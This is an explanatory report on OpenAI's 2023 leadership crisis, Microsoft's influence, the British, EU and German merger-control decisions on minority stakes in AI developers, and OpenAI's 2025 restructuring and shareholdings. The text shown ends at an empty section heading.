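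Microsoft's job offer gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go together. An employee who resigned alone would have lost unvested equity and access to OpenAI's models and computers, but a team that moved to Microsoft could expect to keep much of this. The offer was believable because Microsoft already ran the supercomputers that OpenAI used and had a licence to its technology. Nadella made a similar point at the trial when he said that the technology would not disappear if OpenAI imploded. The British regulator's published account of these days mentions no threat to cut off OpenAI's computing power.

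### Monday 20 November: the employees' letter

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to Good Morning America, nearly all of the roughly 800 employees signed it. Publishing the letter added to the pressure, because customers and investors could now see that the board might soon oversee a company with almost no staff. *Amazon’s big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* (Colvin and Robison, 2023) cites a report that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic during the crisis.

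Employees had money at stake too, because the equity OpenAI had promised them would lose its value if the company collapsed. Like Microsoft, OpenAI's other investors could not replace the directors. The British regulator attributes Altman's return to Altman himself, the executives, the staff and Microsoft, and does not list other investors. This is weak evidence that the other investors mattered less, because the regulator was investigating only Microsoft's influence.

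The three outside directors held no shares, so a fall in the shares' value could not hurt them. Sutskever had a stake, which he put at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), but he testified that he had not worried about losing it. Equity seems to have influenced the board only indirectly, by giving employees a reason to threaten to leave.

The directors disagreed about how much the threat should matter. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A non-profit whose purpose is to benefit humanity may do better to lose its company than to let it cause harm. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be right,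 but did not think the board faced them.

### Tuesday 21 November: the settlement

Early on Tuesday Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. Altman, meanwhile, was negotiating with the directors and texting Microsoft's executives about who might replace them. The unredacted messages appear in GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*. Scott replied "strong, strong no" to the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Greene, as well as to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and later testified that he did so because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation.

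By evening Altman was proposing a board of technology executive Bret Taylor, former US treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Smith thought Summers "too risky". Altman said he would accept Summers and asked whether Microsoft could too, and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. OpenAI announced the deal that night with Summers on the board.

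GeekWire described Microsoft's part in these messages as close to a "shadow veto". The evidence for a veto is mixed. Greene and Gordon did not join the board, but the messages do not show that they would have joined without the objections, and Summers joined even though Smith had objected to him. Nadella testified that the board was free to ignore his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion. The British regulator concluded that Microsoft's role in choosing the directors was not decisive, and that in the crisis overall Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver", but it also thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

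The directors still had to vote, because nobody else could reinstate Altman or appoint their successors. Sutskever voted to bring him back and told the jury that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said. The old board also secured some concessions: D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman lost his, and the dismissal would be investigated.

In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played to the jury, Altman said that the board had the legal power to dismiss him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. When OpenAI's own lawyer questioned him, he stressed that the old board had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its successors, according to Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Both descriptions are accurate, because the board never lost its formal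 power but could not use it to keep Altman out without losing most of the company's staff.

In the economists' models of monitoring, large investors restrain managers. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, instead helped Altman against the board, the only body able to replace him. It had good financial reasons to do so, since it depended on OpenAI's staff and technology and had dealt mainly with Altman. It also knew little about the board's complaints and had no duty to the non-profit's mission.

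### The board's defence and its critics

The directors' main defence is that they could not do their job if they could not believe the chief executive. McCauley testified that the board's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that this depended on management keeping the directors informed. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she described repeated crises and resistance to oversight, and said the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman was telling them. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behaviour rather than any one action. Murati wanted Altman to stay, but she too testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

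On this view, the board did not have to wait for an unsafe release, because without reliable information it could not judge whether a release was safe. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that a non-profit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. He was asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and misled others about whether it needed one, and he said that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have stopped the discussions, the directors also had a reason to keep them secret. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and concluded that the board had acted within its discretion and that its public statement accurately described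 its reasons.

Critics fault both the board's evidence and its process. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. One allegation concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone before that board. He said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

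The board also failed to win over people whose support it needed. Murati, whom it had chosen as interim chief executive, pressed for a fuller justification and thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Nadella called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Altman denied trying to deceive the directors and told the jury he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

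WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This contradicts the popular story that the board was trying to stop a particular dangerous model, but safety was still part of the background. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing AGI safely. The review is also limited as evidence because Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the settlement, commissioned it, and OpenAI published only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted.

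The criticism of the board's methods is better supported, because both WilmerHale and a director who voted for the dismissal agree with it. It is harder to tell from the public evidence whether Altman deserved to lose his job. With more preparation, the board might have won some support among the staff, but Microsoft could still have hired them.

### The new board and Microsoft's observer seat

The changes took effect on 29 November 2023, when Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and Taylor became its chair. That day, *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023) cited reports that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat on the enlarged board. OpenAI then announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer, who could attend board meetings and hear what the directors were considering. Microsoft had pushed for the position after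 the dismissal, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Having an observer made Microsoft less likely to be surprised again, but gave it no formal say over the chief executive.

In March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, the board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also elected three new directors: Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in November; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created a whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered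 that he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024. In its letter to OpenAI, Microsoft cited the new board's progress and wrote that its "limited role as an observer" was no longer necessary. Redmond Channel Partner's *Antitrust Worries Pull Microsoft from OpenAI's Board* (2024) describes the move as probably meant to ease regulators' concerns. The British regulator had been investigating since December 2023 whether the crisis had increased Microsoft's control over OpenAI, and it later counted the loss of the seat as a sign that Microsoft's influence had limits. The two explanations for Microsoft's departure are compatible, and Microsoft gave up little by leaving. It kept its licence, its supply contract and its veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, which OpenAI would need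 it to waive to restructure in 2025.

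## British and European merger reviews of minority stakes in AI developers

Microsoft could not vote on who ran OpenAI, but merger authorities look at influence as well as votes. The minimum influence a deal must give an investor before authorities can review it differs between Britain, the European Union and Germany. Between 2023 and 2025, authorities in all three looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and concluded that they had no power to review it, so none decided whether it harmed competition.

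### The three British levels of control

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal if two businesses "cease to be distinct" and the deal passes a size test. Businesses cease to be distinct when one gains control of the other, and British law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means more than half the votes, followed by de facto control and then material influence.

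The two lower levels, material influence and de facto control, both concern a company's policy, by which the CMA means the company's behaviour in the marketplace, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives. An investor that can only veto proposed policies may have material influence, but not de facto control, though the CMA acknowledges that there is no "bright line" between the two. The CMA considers votes, board seats, supply contracts, and loans that give the lender more rights than it needs to protect its money.

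The CMA can review a deal that moves an investor to a higher level of control, but not one that adds to its influence within the same level. If a cloud company buys 20% of an AI developer and gets a board seat, which together give it material influence, the CMA can review the purchase. The cloud company may later increase its influence by lending the developer money, becoming its only supplier of computing and licensing its models. The CMA cannot review these later deals until they allow the cloud company to determine the developer's policy. The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, starting when the deal takes place or when the CMA learns the material facts, whichever is later.

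The size tests that determine whether the CMA can review a deal have changed since its first AI cases. In 2024, a deal qualified if the target's UK turnover was above £70 million, or if the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK and the deal increased that share. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025. The UK government's *Refining our competition regime*, a consultation paper from January 2026, also describes a newer "hybrid" test. A deal meets this test if one party already has a 33% share of supply and a UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some connection with the UK. The deal does not have to increase either party's share.

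### Why the investigation began in 2023

The CMA believes Microsoft acquired material influence over OpenAI with its first investment in July 2019. It did not investigate at the time, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on 1 February 2023, just after agreeing to invest another $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed Microsoft's level of control. By then the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed.

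Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 suggested that Microsoft might have increased its influence over OpenAI to de facto control, and the CMA opened its investigation on 8 December. It was concerned that Microsoft could use such control to restrict its rivals' access to OpenAI's models, especially in cloud services and office software, where Microsoft was already strong. It was also concerned that other suppliers of AI computing would lose an important potential customer if OpenAI had to buy from Microsoft.

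During the investigation Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. This did Microsoft little harm, because the CMA was too late to act on influence acquired then. It also meant that the CMA could now act only on a move to de facto control. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had either level of control, but in September 2024 it changed its account and described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs. OpenAI had a reason to stress its dependence, because the two companies were changing their computing contracts around this time. Their internal documents are better evidence than their submissions, but the published decision omits much of what those documents contained, at the companies' request.

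### Money and governance

Microsoft had few formal rights under the 2023 agreements. But the CMA reasoned that a company may depend so heavily on one investor's money that the investor gains influence, or even control, without any formal rights.

The internal documents showed regular contact between Microsoft and OpenAI's senior managers. The CMA also found instances of Microsoft using its position as OpenAI's largest funder to "exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy". Its evidence included documents from before the 2023 agreements and a strategy paper that Microsoft's senior managers prepared in August 2023, three months before the board dismissed Altman.

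By the end of the investigation, OpenAI relied less heavily on Microsoft for money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital, SoftBank and the chip company Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks.

The CMA also gave some weight to changes in the non-profit's board, which grew from four members in December 2023 to ten in January 2025, with Altman the only executive among them. It thought the larger board might oversee decisions more closely. This is weaker evidence that Microsoft had lost influence, because Microsoft had dealt mainly with OpenAI's managers. A larger board would reduce Microsoft's influence through them only if it supervised them more closely.

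### Computing

Microsoft had more leverage as OpenAI's only supplier of computing, under a 2023 contract due to last about eight years. Microsoft was to build a series of supercomputers, which OpenAI had to buy. OpenAI's need for computing grew so quickly that the companies had to sign additional agreements by 2024.

The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its control over this supply. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and services and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA did not identify the conduct in the published text, so outsiders cannot judge how severe the pressure was.

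In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had given up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing capacity. It now had a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could buy elsewhere anything Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres for OpenAI in the United States.

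These changes mattered because a supplier's threat to hold back capacity is much less powerful if the customer can buy it elsewhere. Without another supplier, OpenAI might have had to give up any plan that Microsoft would not support with computing, whereas now it could go ahead at some extra cost or delay. But Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build its models into their own products. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could still use computing to exert a high degree of influence.

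### Intellectual property and sales

OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence and had to disclose certain information to it. Each company received a share of the other's revenue from the technology, and both faced restrictions on how they could sell products based on it.

The CMA gave a few examples of how this worked. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company seems to have built its own product using OpenAI's API. This is consistent with Microsoft being able to discourage deals it disliked, but the published account does not establish that Microsoft stopped this one. Apple also approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal, so it is weak evidence of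 whether OpenAI could have gone ahead against Microsoft's wishes.

There was better evidence that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed directly for Microsoft's business customers, and in May 2024 it announced features that worked with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's file storage. Microsoft supplied these examples and had an interest in showing that OpenAI was independent, but the launches were public.

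### Why "a high level of material influence" was not enough

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control its commercial policy. OpenAI had found new investors, obtained computing from other suppliers and pursued deals with third parties, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, so its level of control had not changed and there was no merger to review. The CMA did not decide whether the partnership met either size test or reduced competition.

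The result seems to have been fairly close. At this stage the CMA needed to believe only that there "is or may be" a merger situation, which is a low standard. It said it reached its conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft had announced the most important of these only six weeks earlier. The CMA did not say what it would have decided under the old contracts, but its wording suggests the case for de facto control was stronger under them.

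The investigation lasted almost 15 months, and the CMA judged the partnership as it stood at the end. An investor under investigation can therefore improve its position by loosening its contracts before the decision. OpenAI's growing demand for computing is enough to explain the January 2025 changes, so their timing does not show that Microsoft made them to influence the CMA. The decision also covers only the partnership "in its current form". OpenAI had already announced plans to restructure, and the CMA noted that the size of Microsoft's stake in the new company and the rights attached to it were still uncertain.

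### The other British decisions

The CMA examined four other arrangements between large technology companies and AI developers in 2024 and found that it could review only one of them.

| Arrangement | Decision | Did the large company gain control at any level? | Tests of size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Not decisive | No jurisdiction |
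| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, by taking on staff and technology | Passed | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left open | Failed | No jurisdiction |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Not decisive | No jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, with no move up | Left open | No jurisdiction |

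Mistral, a French developer, was the easiest case. Microsoft had invested €15 million, which would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. The CMA also considered Mistral's commitment to buy computing from Microsoft, their distribution agreement and the chance that they would develop products together. It did not think these ties made Mistral dependent enough for Microsoft to influence or control its commercial policy, which is the test the CMA explained in its later decision on OpenAI.

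Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic was far larger, but the CMA did not have to decide how much influence it gave Amazon, because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not meet the 25% share of supply test. A similar deal today might well meet the hybrid test, because Amazon is one of the largest cloud providers in Britain and Anthropic's share of the market would not matter.

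In Google's case, the CMA did decide the question of influence. Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic and had no board seat or power to appoint directors. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and sold its models through Amazon's cloud, so it did not depend on Google alone. Microsoft also lacked the power to appoint directors at OpenAI, but before 2025 OpenAI depended on it as its only supplier of computing. Having two competing suppliers as investors probably gave Anthropic more freedom than either investment would have alone.

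A company can acquire a business without buying its shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American chatbot developer, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Because the CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger, it could probably also have reviewed a mass move of OpenAI's employees to Microsoft in November 2023. Microsoft's offer to hire them helped to bring Altman back before anyone had to move.

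### Decisive influence in the European Union

The EU's test is harder to meet than the British one. Its Merger Regulation covers lasting changes of control, and defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a business through rights, contracts or other means. A minority investor can have decisive influence if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers, because the company then cannot set its commercial strategy without the investor's agreement. Vetoes over capital changes, a sale of the company or its dissolution normally do not give an investor control, because they protect its investment.

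Most of Microsoft's known vetoes over OpenAI were protective, and it had no veto over the choice of chief executive. Under EU law, a long and important supply contract can contribute to decisive influence when the supplier also holds a stake in the company, so Microsoft's position as sole supplier was potentially relevant. But the influence must also be lasting, and Microsoft's power during a five-day crisis would be hard to describe that way, even if it had determined the outcome.

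In January 2024 the European Commission began checking whether it could review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under the EU Merger Regulation. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI and that the Commission would ask for more information about the exclusivity clauses in their agreement. The Commission could examine those clauses under the EU's rules on anti-competitive agreements and abuse of dominance, which do not require one company to control the other.

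### Competitively significant influence in Germany

German law is broader, covering purchases of 25% or more of a company's shares and any smaller connection that gives the buyer "competitively significant influence". A small stake can be enough if other rights, such as a board seat or privileged access to information, give the investor real influence over how the company competes.

On 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, announced that Microsoft had gained competitively significant influence over OpenAI with its 2019 investment. But German merger control also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany, and OpenAI had none when Microsoft made that investment. The authority said it would look again if Microsoft increased its influence. When two companies already have a reviewable connection,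 German law treats a further deal between them as a new merger only if it substantially strengthens that connection.

The same requirement prevented a review of Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection. In November 2024 the Bundeskartellamt concluded that Microsoft's hiring of nearly all of Inflection's staff and licensing of its technology amounted to a merger, but that Inflection did not have substantial operations in Germany. Despite the wide definition of influence, neither deal could be reviewed because the developer had too little business in the country when the deal took place.

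### Influence acquired in steps

Critics charge that these tests miss influence that an investor builds up gradually, and the history of Microsoft and OpenAI supports them. In 2019 OpenAI was too small in Britain and Germany to attract a review or qualify for one. By 2023 it was one of the most important AI companies in the world, but Microsoft's influence was no longer new, so the CMA could have acted only if Microsoft had gained de facto control. Between 2019 and 2023 Microsoft invested another $12 billion and OpenAI became much more dependent on Microsoft's computing, without any transaction that the CMA thought it could review.

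The rule has a reasonable defence. If every increase in influence counted as a merger, a developer and its main supplier might face a review each time they renewed a contract, and investors would be less sure that their earlier deals were safe. An investigation in 2019 would also have had to predict the effects of products that did not yet exist. But neither argument is a good reason to exempt an investor from review permanently because the company was small at the time of the first investment. A law could give authorities a second opportunity for review when the company reaches a certain size, without making every new contract reviewable.

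The authorities also say that a lack of jurisdiction over a partnership does not clear it of competition concerns. The CMA wrote that its decision was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership. Vestager's interest in the exclusivity clauses reflected the same distinction. Authorities can still use the ordinary rules against anti-competitive conduct, and since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to impose conduct requirements on technology companies that it designates as having "strategic market status". These powers deal with particular practices or markets and, unlike a merger review, do not let an authority assess the whole relationship between an investor and a developer.

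### British proposals for a closed list

In January 2026 the UK government proposed to make the British tests more predictable. The CMA's guidance gives examples of what may create material influence or de facto control, but the law does not limit what it can consider. The government thought this made it especially hard for businesses to predict whether the CMA would review minority investments and strategic partnerships. It proposed a closed list of factors for both levels:

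- a threshold for shares or votes, for example 15%, or a holding of any size in combination with other factors;
- seats on the board or the right to appoint directors;
- special voting rights or vetoes over strategic decisions;
- access to confidential strategic information;
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements.

The list covers nearly everything that mattered in the OpenAI case. Microsoft's computing contract and licence were commercial arrangements, and its board observer had access to confidential information. It is less clear whether the list covers Microsoft's offer to employ OpenAI's staff, which was made to individual employees and was not an arrangement with the company. The proposals also do not solve the problem of gradual influence, because a closed list changes what the CMA can consider but keeps the rule that an investor must move up a level.

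The CMA supported the closed list of factors in March 2026. Its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* says the list is in line with current practice and needs no additions. Lawyers disagree about how much the change would matter. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* describes the CMA's power to review mergers as one of the broadest of any authority and presents the proposal as a way of narrowing it. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* doubts that the package would materially reduce the risk of intervention. The second view is more convincing for AI partnerships because the category of "commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements" is so wide.

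The proposals are not yet law. The UK government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, before formally responding to its consultation (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Pushing ahead*). HSF Kramer expected the bill to make it clearer whether the CMA is likely to review a merger (*King’s Speech*, 2026). At the end of October 2026 the government was still analysing the consultation responses, so the open-ended tests remained in force.

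### New European guidelines, same definition of control

The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, which will apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026), they replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and give more weight to innovation and investment. For the first time, they include guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer may be trying to shut down a product or technology that a rival is developing.

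The guidelines explain how the Commission will judge the effects on competition of mergers it has the power to review. They do not alter the Merger Regulation, which defines control. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said when she announced the draft in April, "We don't change the regulation, but we evolve in the way we read it."

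Andreas Mundt, the president of the Bundeskartellamt, was more critical. In June he called the draft "the product of much political influence" and said it was meant to give the Commission flexibility that it probably would not have had under the old guidelines, according to MLex (2026). That flexibility could affect whether the Commission approves a large technology company's purchase of an AI developer. It would not help the Commission review a minority stake like Microsoft's in 2024, because an investor without decisive influence still falls outside the regulation.

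## OpenAI since 2025: a foundation that appoints the board

OpenAI gave up its capped-profit structure on 28 October 2025, nearly eight months after the British regulator closed its case. Its for-profit business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, although it received about a quarter of the shares, slightly fewer than Microsoft.

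### The plan OpenAI dropped

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have left the non-profit with no special role in the company. The new corporation would have run the business, and the non-profit would have hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of the plan's critics, cites press reports that the non-profit would get shares worth about $30 billion, between 9% and 19% of the company.

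The plan was subject to review by two state attorneys general, who can go to court to protect a charity's assets and purpose. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and coordinated it with Rob Bonta of California. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes because of its discussions with the offices, which is compatible with Delaware's account.

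Microsoft had to agree too, because it could veto changes to OpenAI's structure. It also reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, which complicated the negotiations, according to The Decoder. The two companies reached a provisional agreement in September 2025. SoftBank announced a $22.5 billion investment in March on the condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, and approved the money only in October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

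Gomes and Novaes's theory of deadlock would predict this kind of delay where an investor can veto a restructuring. The delay is weak evidence for the theory, though, because OpenAI could not safely have finished before the attorneys general did, even if Microsoft had agreed on the first day.

### Who owns the shares

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits, and all shareholders now benefit from the company's growth in proportion to their shares.

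In exchange, the Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the caps. It reportedly owned only about 2% of the equity under the old structure. It now gets a larger share of the gains if OpenAI has ordinary success, but a smaller share if the company is extremely successful. A warrant partly makes up for this by giving the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the closing, so that would require a value above roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange was fair, since OpenAI has disclosed neither the old caps in full nor the size of the warrant.

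The Foundation reported in its tax filing that it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are probably the warrant.

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia and others, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% if all the money bought new shares. The same arithmetic gives the other holders' stakes, assuming Microsoft bought nothing and OpenAI issued no other shares.

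| Holder | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% |
| Employees and other earlier investors | 47% | 40.3% |
| Buyers of the new shares | 0% | 14.3% |

The Foundation's percentage stake fell, but the value of its holding rose from about $130 billion to about $190 billion. Its right to appoint directors did not change, because that right comes from a separate class of shares that OpenAI did not sell.

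The Foundation's stake may shrink further. In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly suggested that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity. If OpenAI issued new shares to do this, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3% to about 21.2%. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, its stake would fall to 17.3% and the other investors' stakes would not change. OpenAI has not said where the shares would come from.

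### The Foundation's special shares and the other shareholders' votes

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N shares. As long as it holds them, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. It also has protective provisions like those that Microsoft used to have. A memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI lists the actions for which the company needs the Foundation's written approval:

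- amending its corporate governance guidelines;
- changing its stated mission;
- merging, selling itself or selling material assets;
- issuing more Class N shares;
- creating or issuing other shares that vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for one ordinary class;
- changing its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N shares.

The other shareholders' one significant power over the board is that they can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's certificate of incorporation allows shareholders to remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

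This power would be hard to use. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against removal with its original 26%, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining votes. With the Foundation at 22.3%, they need about 86%. In both cases they would need Microsoft's votes, because the other holders together have less than two thirds of all votes. Dilution therefore makes the Foundation's directors slightly easier to remove. Shareholders could pressure individual directors by threatening to remove them, but they could not install a board of their own, because the Foundation would still choose the successors.

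The Foundation can block a merger or sale of the company by refusing approval, but Microsoft could block one only if other shareholders also voted against it.

The Foundation can also give up its control. Under the California memorandum, its board decides whether to surrender the Class N shares. Surrender would presumably count as a change of control, in which case the Foundation would first have to notify the attorney general.

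### What Microsoft gained and lost

Microsoft's earlier licence excluded AGI. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, the new one runs through 2032 and includes AGI models, and an independent panel verifies whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first. It has no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

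If the panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, the companies' revenue-sharing agreement will also end, according to their joint announcement of 28 October 2025. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API last only until AGI. Microsoft would therefore still lose a lot, but it would keep its access to OpenAI's models, which it would have lost under the old terms. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the non-profit to govern, which left open the possibility of keeping it off the market. Now the Foundation can influence what happens to AGI only through its safety powers and its choice of directors.

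Microsoft seems to have lost its veto over mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure. OpenAI says only the Foundation has special voting and governance rights in the new company, and Microsoft holds the same type of stock as other investors.

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud provider, except for the API, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange for its consent, Microsoft got this order, a long licence and a 27% stake with no cap on its profits. These terms fit the view that an investor with a veto will trade its consent for benefits rather than block a deal.

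### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta set nearly identical conditions for not opposing the restructuring. The most important one, written into the company's certificate of incorporation, requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against shareholders' financial interests. The rule does not cover other subjects on which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying, and OpenAI has not published its own definition of "safety and security".

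The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The California memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's authority goes back to a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not published.

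The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may observe all the company's board meetings. A second director also had to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026.

A majority of the company's directors must be independent. Employees and managers don't count as independent, and neither does anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's own board decides which relationships do so. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten people on the Foundation's board in early September 2026 as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All six were also among the company's nine directors, so on a strict reading only three of the nine would be independent.

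The ties vary in strength. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's supply terms affect Sierra's whole business. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a large customer through its Poe service. A bank that only buys OpenAI's products for its staff can switch suppliers more easily.

Other conditions are meant to keep the two offices informed. The California memorandum requires the Foundation to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to study such a proposal at the Foundation's expense. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior managers must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year,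 which is more than Delaware's statute requires.

### If OpenAI breaks the conditions

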